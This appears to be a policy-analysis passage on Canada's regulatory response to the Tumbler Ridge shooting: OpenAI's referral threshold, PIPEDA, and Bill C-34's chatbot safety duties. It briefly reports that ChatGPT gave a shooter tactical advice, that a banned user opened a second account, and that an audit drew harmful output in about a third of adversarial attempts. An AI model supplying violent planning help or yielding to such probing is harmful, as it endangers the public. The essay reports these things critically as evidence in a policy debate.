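The government had good reason to ask OpenAI for the documents in March. Solomon said the company had agreed to cooperate, and passing even a short disclosure law would have taken months. But the government could have drafted the law at the same time.

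Geist's proposal would have suited this situation well, because Parliament could have required disclosure without first knowing what it would reveal. He wants a law that makes companies disclose their user safety policies, including their standards for deciding whether to do more than ban a user. Companies would also publish yearly totals of their disclosures to governments and police. He thinks Tumbler Ridge showed that the system was so opaque that a minister had to meet with executives to understand it.

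Geist's position has two problems. First, he says the public should judge OpenAI on its processes and whether it followed them. But the company may well have followed its process in June 2025, and the process was probably the main fault. Geist partly answers this by saying that governments should develop uniform requirements if the disclosed standards turn out to be too strict. Second, full publication could teach dangerous users what to leave out of their messages. If there were a regulator, the company could give it the details in confidence and publish only the general rule.

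Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy wanted the government to create an independent commission at once. They sent their brief to Solomon and Miller on February 24, the day the ministers first met OpenAI. They urged the government to revive parts of its Online Harms Act, which had never become law, and add consumer chatbots to the services it covered. The commission could then have required companies to provide risk assessments, safety plans and details of how they flag conversations and decide whether to call the police. Owen and Hayes argue that if such a body had existed, the government "would already know" what it had summoned OpenAI to explain.

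Geist thinks the Online Harms Act was the wrong place to regulate chatbots. The Act was designed for social media, where a post can reach a huge audience, while a conversation with a chatbot is closer to a private message. Applying the Act to chatbots would therefore weaken its privacy protections. He is right about the old text, but Owen and Hayes were asking for a revised one, and most of the duties they list would not make a company read more conversations. They also oppose a law that puts reporting to the police first, because such a law acts only when harm is already close and does not address how companies design their products.

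Geist and the McGill researchers disagree mainly about which statute to use. Both want the law to make companies disclose their thresholds, and both are wary of forcing companies to report users to the police. *Four things to watch out for in the Digital Safety Act*, a later paper from the McGill researchers' centre, recommends a narrow duty for companies to report on their own safety decisions. For example, a company might have to tell the regulator that it had banned a user over violence and decided not to refer the case to police. The regulator could then examine the decision without the police necessarily learning the user's name.

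The table sets out how much each proposal depended on facts that only OpenAI had.

| Proposal | Supporter | What Ottawa needed to learn first | Main danger of a badly written law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety policies and yearly totals | Geist | Very little | Dangerous users learn how to avoid detection |
| A regulator that covers chatbots and can demand risk assessments | Owen and Hayes | Which services and harms to cover | Companies monitor users more to protect themselves |
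| An enforceable duty to report dangerous users | Giansante | Error rates, and how many people each threshold would catch | Many false reports to police |
| A threshold set by Parliament, with independent assessment | Bélisle-Pipon | The same, plus the number of cases to assess | Delays, and more people reading private conversations |

The first two proposals did not need the institute's findings. Some of the government's own advisers had also told it to act on chatbots, according to rdnewsnow's *Online harms bill should cover AI chatbots say some on Ottawa's advisory group* (2026), published ten days before Solomon's remark. In March, Hayes and Linley-Mota (2026) argued in *Chatbots and Canada’s AI Governance Gap* that if young people without special training could identify sensible rules for chatbots, Ottawa lacked political will rather than knowledge. That is a fair answer to a minister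 who says he can't regulate at all until he has seen a company's files, although it somewhat understates how much harder it is to draft a rule than to recognise that one is needed.

Researchers can also learn a good deal about chatbots without those files. The Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested products from Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in long conversations designed to draw out harmful material. About one in three attempts succeeded. These were deliberate attacks, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures, and the audit did not cover referrals. Still, a government could use findings like these to write rules on how chatbots respond to violent users.

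### Would the review have answered the question in time?

Solomon had little reason on April 30 to expect a quick answer. The institute was still settling what OpenAI would provide, couldn't compel the company to provide anything, and had announced no date for its report. He told reporters that the work was "well underway", and he may have known of progress he couldn't discuss. But a plan to wait for information is much easier to defend if it includes an end date.

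The government doesn't seem to have waited for the report. It introduced Bill C-34, which the McGill centre describes as the first Canadian bill to impose direct safety duties on AI chatbots, less than six weeks later. A good explanation may be that a bill can set general duties and leave details such as thresholds until more information is available. But if that was possible in June, it was possible in April, and Solomon could have said then that the law would come first and the review would help fill in the details.

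The review also did not protect the government from the kind of pressure Holmes described. On September 29, five days after Mother Jones published its account of the shooter's chats, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it was unclear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one. If legislators wait for the pressure to ease before deciding, another shocking story may come first, and they will then have to act under the pressure they had hoped to avoid.

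### Was waiting cheaper than a bad rule?

A delay of several weeks probably did little harm. A bill takes months to pass, and a new regulator takes longer to set up, so a law introduced in April would not have protected anyone in May. OpenAI had also loosened its referral criteria by then. A bad reporting law, however, could send police to thousands of harmless people before Parliament corrected it.

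This comparison favours waiting only if the alternative is a reporting law. A badly drafted disclosure law would probably create some needless paperwork and help some users who wanted to avoid detection, which is much less serious than a reporting law that could send armed officers to the wrong house. Waiting also left other chatbot companies free to keep using thresholds that Ottawa had never seen, a problem that OpenAI's new criteria did nothing to reduce.

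Bélisle-Pipon also objected to waiting on political grounds. He argued in March that OpenAI was offering concessions to head off binding legislation, and that Canada's bargaining power would fade as public attention moved on. If ministers accepted the company's pledges as enough, he said, other companies would expect the same treatment. He thought OpenAI was acting as a sensible company does when no law applies to it, by offering as little as would satisfy politicians, and he did not accuse it of bad faith.

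His suspicion had some support in California. EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, reports that in March a coalition of child safety and technology organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw a ballot initiative on AI and children. The coalition said the measure was designed to protect the company and would limit families' ability to sue. These groups campaign for stricter rules, so their description is not neutral, but OpenAI itself had proposed the measure they objected to.

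*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI wanted US law to require independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before companies release powerful models, so the company did not oppose all binding rules. However, the rules it requested depend on what a model can do, and they would not necessarily reveal how OpenAI decides whether to report a user. OpenAI could sincerely want regulation of dangerous models and still prefer to decide for itself when to report users.

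Bélisle-Pipon's worst fear did not come true, because the government introduced a bill in June instead of treating OpenAI's pledges as a settlement. His warning about bargaining power was still reasonable. OpenAI had the most reason to cooperate in the weeks after the shooting, when ministers were threatening to legislate, and the government used that time to ask for pledges.

Trade may have been another reason for the delay. Owen and Hayes wrote in February that Ottawa's hesitation to regulate American technology companies was understandable given the trade environment, although they thought public safety should come first. Solomon did not give trade as his reason on April 30. If trade concerns did influence the government, no finding by the institute could have resolved them.

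### Did Solomon contradict himself?

Solomon had sounded much tougher earlier in the year, when he told OpenAI to "protect our children or the hammer comes down", but by the end of April he was warning against acting too quickly.

The statements are compatible, since a minister can threaten a law and still want time to write it well. When Senator Arnot asked in the Senate on April 14 whether companies would go on setting their own standards, Solomon replied that "we will not rely simply on self‑regulation", then added in the same answer that "we have to get good information to make good law". The April 30 remark repeated the second point.

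The threat to legislate and the decision to wait do conflict as a strategy. The threat could work only if OpenAI expected a slow or partial response to bring legislation closer. Once Solomon said that the government had to see the company's information before regulating, a slow response could delay legislation instead. His statement gave OpenAI less reason to hurry, although nothing public shows that the company delayed for this reason.

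Solomon's promise to the Senate was also weaker than it sounded, because the law he cited was a planned update of the privacy act, which would not necessarily say when a company must warn the police. On April 30 the government still had not decided whether its online harms bill would cover chatbots. Solomon could have remained cautious and still kept up the threat of legislation by giving OpenAI a public deadline to hand over its protocols and promising a disclosure bill if it missed the date.

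## What did Canadian law require, and what would Bill C-34 change?

In June 2025, Canadian privacy law allowed a company to warn the police about a dangerous user in some circumstances, but did not require it to. Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, would make chatbot companies disclose their criteria for calling the police, and a new regulator could check what they disclosed. The regulator would also issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP, but these would not be legally binding.

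### What the privacy law allowed

The main federal privacy law for businesses is the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), or PIPEDA. It bars companies from disclosing personal information without the person's knowledge or consent, apart from a list of exceptions. Two of them matter most here:

- **Crime.** A company may go to a government institution on its own initiative if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information relates to a breach of the law that "has been, is being or is about to be committed".
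- **Emergencies.** A company may share information with a person who has to deal with an emergency in which somebody's "life, health or security" is under threat. If the person whom the information is about is alive, the company must tell that person in writing without delay.

A company that used the emergency exception to report a possible attacker would have to notify that person in writing, which could be dangerous. The crime exception doesn't require this notice, so it suits such reports better.

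Canadian law probably allowed OpenAI to call the RCMP in June 2025. But the exception's words "about to be committed" involve timing, as does "imminent" in OpenAI's own test. If reviewers thought the user might kill someone but had no idea when, a cautious lawyer could have questioned whether the exception applied. Still, a regulator seems very unlikely to punish a company for an honest warning about a possible mass shooting. In the letter, O'Leary also attributed the decision not to call the police to OpenAI's own threshold rather than a legal obstacle.

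Both exceptions use the word "may", so they allow disclosure but don't require it. PIPEDA also permits any disclosure that another law requires, and a Canadian law requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material. Canada seems to have had no similar statute for threats of violence. British Columbia has been asking the federal government to create a reporting rule, and Bill C-34 would have a minister consider later whether to impose one. The families suing OpenAI argue that it had a duty to warn anyway, but no court has ruled on that.

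Two earlier federal bills might have given Ottawa more control over AI companies, but both died when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of a larger bill that would also have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules. Bill C-63, which contained the Online Harms Act, dealt with seven kinds of harmful content on social media. Neither bill set a threshold for reporting a chatbot user to the police.

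### Which chatbots the bill would cover

Miller introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026. The first-reading text, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), defines a chatbot service as an AI system that people in Canada can reach through a public website or app and that holds adaptive, human-like conversations. Its answers can't be fully scripted in advance, and it must be able to simulate a "sustained human-like relationship", such as a friendship or therapy.

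ChatGPT fits this definition because the definition depends on what a system can do, not what most people use it for. But the bill would regulate only services with a minimum number of users, which the federal cabinet would set later, and smaller services that cabinet named because they posed a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. Cabinet could also exempt systems that serve a single specified purpose. Until cabinet set the minimum or named a service, the bill's duties would not apply to any chatbot.

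The bill exempts private messages on social media but has no such exemption for conversations with chatbots. Geist had argued before the bill appeared that the two were much alike. However, the bill would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, which partly answers the worry that it would force them to monitor users.

### What a chatbot would have to do in a crisis

Companies would have a "duty to act responsibly", which would cover several more specific duties. Under one of them, if a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to "immediately interrupt its interaction with the user" and direct the user to a crisis service that is open at that moment and staffed by people. The same rule would apply to users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves.

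This goes further than OpenAI's February promise of local help, because listing helplines would not be enough if nobody answered them. But the crisis provisions do not mention the police or set a threshold for a referral. Section 17 of the bill separately requires the new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP, what information to give and how to send it.

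The table compares these provisions with the rules that applied in June 2025.

| Rule | How strong must the evidence be? | How soon must the danger be? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 | Credible planning | Imminent | OpenAI makes a referral |
| PIPEDA's crime exception | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | Under way, past or "about to be committed" | The company may tell the authorities |
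| Bill C-34's crisis duty | The user expresses an intention | No limit | The chatbot must break off and direct the user to human help |
| Bill C-34's RCMP guidelines | "Reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" | No limit | The company should notify the RCMP, in circumstances the guidelines will set out |

In Canadian law, grounds to suspect is a lower standard than grounds to believe. The guidelines could therefore cover many more users than OpenAI's old threshold did. They could also be narrower than the wording in the table, because the Commission would choose the circumstances in which suspicion should lead to a call. It would have to consult the RCMP and the federal privacy commissioner first. If it rejected the privacy commissioner's advice, it would have to explain why.

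The privacy commissioner may well raise a conflict between the guidelines and PIPEDA. Under the guidelines, a company might report a user it suspects is a risk, but PIPEDA's crime exception requires grounds to believe that a crime is about to happen. PIPEDA also allows disclosures that the law requires, but the guidelines are only recommendations. The part of Bill C-34 that creates the new duties does not change PIPEDA's wording. Solomon told senators in April that he was planning to update the privacy act, and the update could remove the conflict by adding an exception for reports that follow the guidelines.

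The bill is also weak on the chatbot's own answers. Companies would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates content that incites violence, but the definition covers only content that "actively encourages" violence or threatens it. A plain answer to a question about weapons does neither. The definition of terrorist content includes providing "training, skills or expertise", but only for violence with a political, religious or ideological purpose. A separate duty on harmful behaviour covers "encouraging" acts that could kill someone.

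The kind of tactical advice that Follman says ChatGPT gave the shooter could therefore fall outside all three provisions. The Commission might read "encouraging" broadly enough to include detailed help, and it could add new types of harmful behaviour by regulation. Parliament could cover such advice more reliably by adding a few words on helping someone plan violence.

### What companies would have to disclose

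Each company would submit a digital safety plan to the Commission for every chatbot it runs. Besides assessing the chatbot's risks and how well its safeguards work, the plan would have to include several things that ministers had tried to get from OpenAI:

- The "criteria and processes, if any" that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police about a possible killer.
- How many times it notified the police, which agencies it told and in what circumstances.
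- The staff and other resources it devotes to meeting its main safety duties.

The names of the agencies would show whether OpenAI was warning the RCMP or still going through the FBI. The company's October figure did not show this.

Companies would have to publish their plans, but the public version could not describe the circumstances of particular police reports or anything else about them that might prejudice an investigation. Companies could also remove trade secrets and confidential technical or commercial information. OpenAI might argue that its detailed referral criteria are confidential, in which case the Commission would see them but the public might get only an outline. This is a fair compromise if the outline shows the threshold for referral.

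The plan would not have to show how many users a company considered reporting but did not. In June 2025, a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report the shooter, and the company decided not to. A plan could list every referral OpenAI made that year without revealing that debate. The Commission could require companies to disclose the number of such cases by regulation, so Parliament would not need to amend the bill.

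### Inspections, orders and fines

The Commission would have several powers that the institute lacks. It could make witnesses testify under oath and produce documents, as a superior court can. Its inspectors could demand relevant records from anyone who had them and enter premises with a warrant or the occupant's consent. If the Commission had reasonable grounds to believe that a company was breaking the law, it could order the company to comply and have the Federal Court enforce the order.

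Enforcement would be harder against a company whose staff and records are in California, since a Canadian warrant would not let an inspector enter an office in San Francisco. Fines would still give OpenAI a reason to cooperate. For an ordinary violation, the maximum would be $10 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. A company that disobeyed an order, obstructed an inspector or misled the Commission could face prosecution and a fine of up to $20 million or 5% of its revenue. A company could avoid liability by showing that it took due care.

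OpenAI would also have less reason to fear that its answers would help people suing it. Information that a company properly designates as confidential would generally not be admissible in court unless the Commission disclosed it or required its disclosure. The institute could not offer this protection when it asked OpenAI for files in the spring. But a California court might not follow the Canadian rule, and the families' lawyers could still seek the original records from OpenAI.

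The inspection powers are meant for checking whether companies comply with the Act, which would not require referrals. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission has no authority to review an individual decision about calling the police. But companies would have to describe their referral criteria truthfully, so the Commission would have good grounds to examine real cases, including those OpenAI dismissed, to find out whether staff followed the criteria in the plan.

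### How the bill would have applied in June 2025

If the bill, its regulations and the RCMP guidelines had been in force when OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's first account, the crisis duty might have applied during the conversations. If she said she intended to kill people, ChatGPT would have had to stop and direct her to a person who could help. But she reportedly described violent scenarios and asked for advice about them, and neither necessarily expresses an intention, so OpenAI could have argued that the duty never applied.

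The bill would not have affected the ban or stopped her from opening a second account, since it contains no specific duty to keep banned users out. The crisis duty would not clearly have covered her last reported exchanges, about when shootings happen during school hours, because someone can ask about that without stating an intention.

Reviewers considering a referral would have had the Commission's guidelines as well as OpenAI's own rule. If the guidelines closely followed the wording of section 17, the account would probably have met them. Reviewers would not have needed a date for the attack, and the long discussion among employees suggests that at least some of them suspected a real risk. If the Commission had chosen a stricter test to limit false positives, the account might not have met it.

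Under the bill, OpenAI could have read the guidelines, decided not to call the RCMP and faced no fine. But if an attack followed, the victims' lawyers would ask why the company had ignored official advice, and a court could treat that advice as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Most legal departments would quickly recognize this as a considerable risk, so the bill would have made a call more likely, perhaps much more likely.

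The bill lets a company's employees send the Commission information about the company's safety measures and ask it to keep their names confidential. An employee who disagreed with the decision might have wanted to do this, but only "a person in Canada" can make these submissions, so the bill might not have helped a reviewer in California. The Commission also isn't a police force, and a complaint about OpenAI's procedures could have waited months for review.

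The surest change is that the government would have known more, because OpenAI's first safety plan would have disclosed that the company required credible and imminent planning before a referral. The Commission could have compared that test with its own guidelines and pressed the company to change it before anyone was hurt.

### British Columbia's objection

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, mainly objects that the bill contains no duty to report. She called it "a promising step" but said it fell short of the province's request for "a clear national reporting threshold for platforms" (B.C. government, 2026). Sharma wanted "clear, enforceable expectations", especially for credible threats of violence, and was concerned about how long the measures would take.

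Miller's answer is the guidelines, which could give Canada a kind of single national threshold, since every regulated chatbot company would get the same advice. But Sharma is right that the Commission couldn't enforce it. The bill also doesn't require consultation with the provinces on the guidelines, although Sharma asked for "a seat at the table" when Ottawa writes them.

There is a good case for starting with guidelines. A company that could lose 3% of its worldwide revenue for failing to report one dangerous user would have a strong incentive to report almost anyone who wrote something frightening. The Commission could use safety plans to learn how many people a reporting threshold would flag before Parliament made it binding.

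But under the bill, this stage could last for years. The minister would have to begin a review within three years of the review section coming into force, and the report would have to recommend whether to create a duty to notify the police. If the section came into force at the end of 2027, the review could begin as late as the end of 2030. The minister would have up to a year after the review ended to give Parliament the report, and creating the duty would require another bill.

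A modest amendment could meet much of Sharma's objection sooner. Companies could still depart from the guidelines, but they would have to explain why to the Commission. The bill already imposes a similar rule on the Commission when it rejects the privacy commissioner's advice.

### How much the bill leaves for later

Geist has criticised how much the bill leaves to regulation, and he has a point. The text lists 31 subjects on which the Commission could make rules, in addition to the matters that cabinet would decide. They include the extra steps a chatbot must take when a user talks about violence, the kinds of harmful behaviour a company must prevent, and when safety plans are due.

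On its face, the power over extra steps in a crisis might let the Commission require a call to the police when a user expresses an intention to kill. OpenAI would have a decent argument against such a rule, because the bill elsewhere treats notification as something companies "should" do and leaves the question of a legal duty to the later review. Parliament could avoid that dispute by clarifying whether the power covers police reports.

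Some delegation is sensible, since chatbots change much faster than Parliament can amend statutes. The Commission would have to publish its proposed regulations and let companies and other interested people comment. The bill sets no similar requirement for the RCMP guidelines, even though they may affect users more than many of the regulations. Publishing a draft of the guidelines would let psychologists, civil liberties groups and the people of Tumbler Ridge point out problems before companies began to rely on them.

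### Did the institute's review shape the bill?

There is little sign that the institute's work influenced the bill, which came six weeks after Solomon said Ottawa would wait. Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* on the bill, a briefing prepared for Miller the day after its introduction, credits earlier policy work and consultations with victims, experts, industry and others. It also mentions the online safety advisory group, which the government reconvened in March, partly to discuss AI. It does not mention the institute or its review of OpenAI.

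The bill's text also suggests this. It has seven categories of harmful content, as Bill C-63 did, and its rules on disclosing the criteria for contacting police resemble what Geist and the McGill researchers had proposed without seeing OpenAI's files. The review might have helped most in deciding what level of danger should lead to a referral, but the bill leaves those details to the Commission. Officials could have written the bill without the institute's advice, because it would require companies to provide the information that ministers lacked.

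Six days earlier, the national AI strategy, *AI for All*, had proposed no statute specific to AI and relied instead on funding, cooperation with companies and updates to existing kinds of law. Bill C-34 fits this approach by regulating chatbots as part of online safety, under the culture minister. It would give the new Commission legal powers over consumer chatbots and leave the institute with none. An AI system that does not hold human-like conversations with the public would generally fall outside the chatbot rules, however dangerous it was.

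A new privacy act could clarify when companies may scan conversations, how long they may keep them, and what they may give to the police. Those rules would protect the many harmless users whom a lower referral threshold would affect. But such a law would mostly limit or permit disclosure, so it would not by itself require a company to call the RCMP.

### The bill in December 2026

By early December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left on Bill C-34 and expected to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill still needed to pass its final votes in the full House and then pass the Senate.

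Miller appeared before the committee on December 1 and told reporters afterwards that he was open to "reasonable" amendments (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*). The Liberals have a majority, so the opposition parties can't change the bill without government support. MediaPolicy.ca doubts that Miller will accept much.

Miller has considered adding video game platforms to the bill. *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms* (Collins, 2026) reports that he originally left them out because their focus is not social media and because covering them would intrude on private messages. MediaPolicy.ca expects the ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of online hate to draw the most attention, but neither would affect when OpenAI calls the police.

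Miller cited Tumbler Ridge at the committee as an example of online hate leading people to hurt others. This is an odd example, because the evidence against OpenAI concerns private conversations with a chatbot and the company's decision not to report them. If MPs think of the shooting mainly as a social media problem, they may pay too little attention to the sections of the bill that deal with what happened at OpenAI.

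On November 27, Miller discussed the bill with his provincial and territorial counterparts, whose premiers had supported federal online safety legislation in principle in July. Canadian Heritage's *Statement by Minister Miller on protecting children in the digital age* (2026) lists age checks, platform accountability and privacy among the meeting's priorities, but not a reporting threshold, so British Columbia's main request may have become a lower priority.

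Even if the bill passes early in 2027, the RCMP guidelines will take longer. Cabinet must bring the law into force, appoint the Commission's members and decide which chatbots it covers, and the Commission must then consult the police and the privacy commissioner. In October, Miller would not give a date for the regulator to open, according to Global News' *Miller says government moving quickly but no timeline for new digital regulator*. The government has set aside money for the regulator, which Collins reported in November would cost $176 million over five years, compared with the $100 million announced for the institute since 2024. Until the Commission is running, OpenAI will keep deciding for itself when to call the RCMP.
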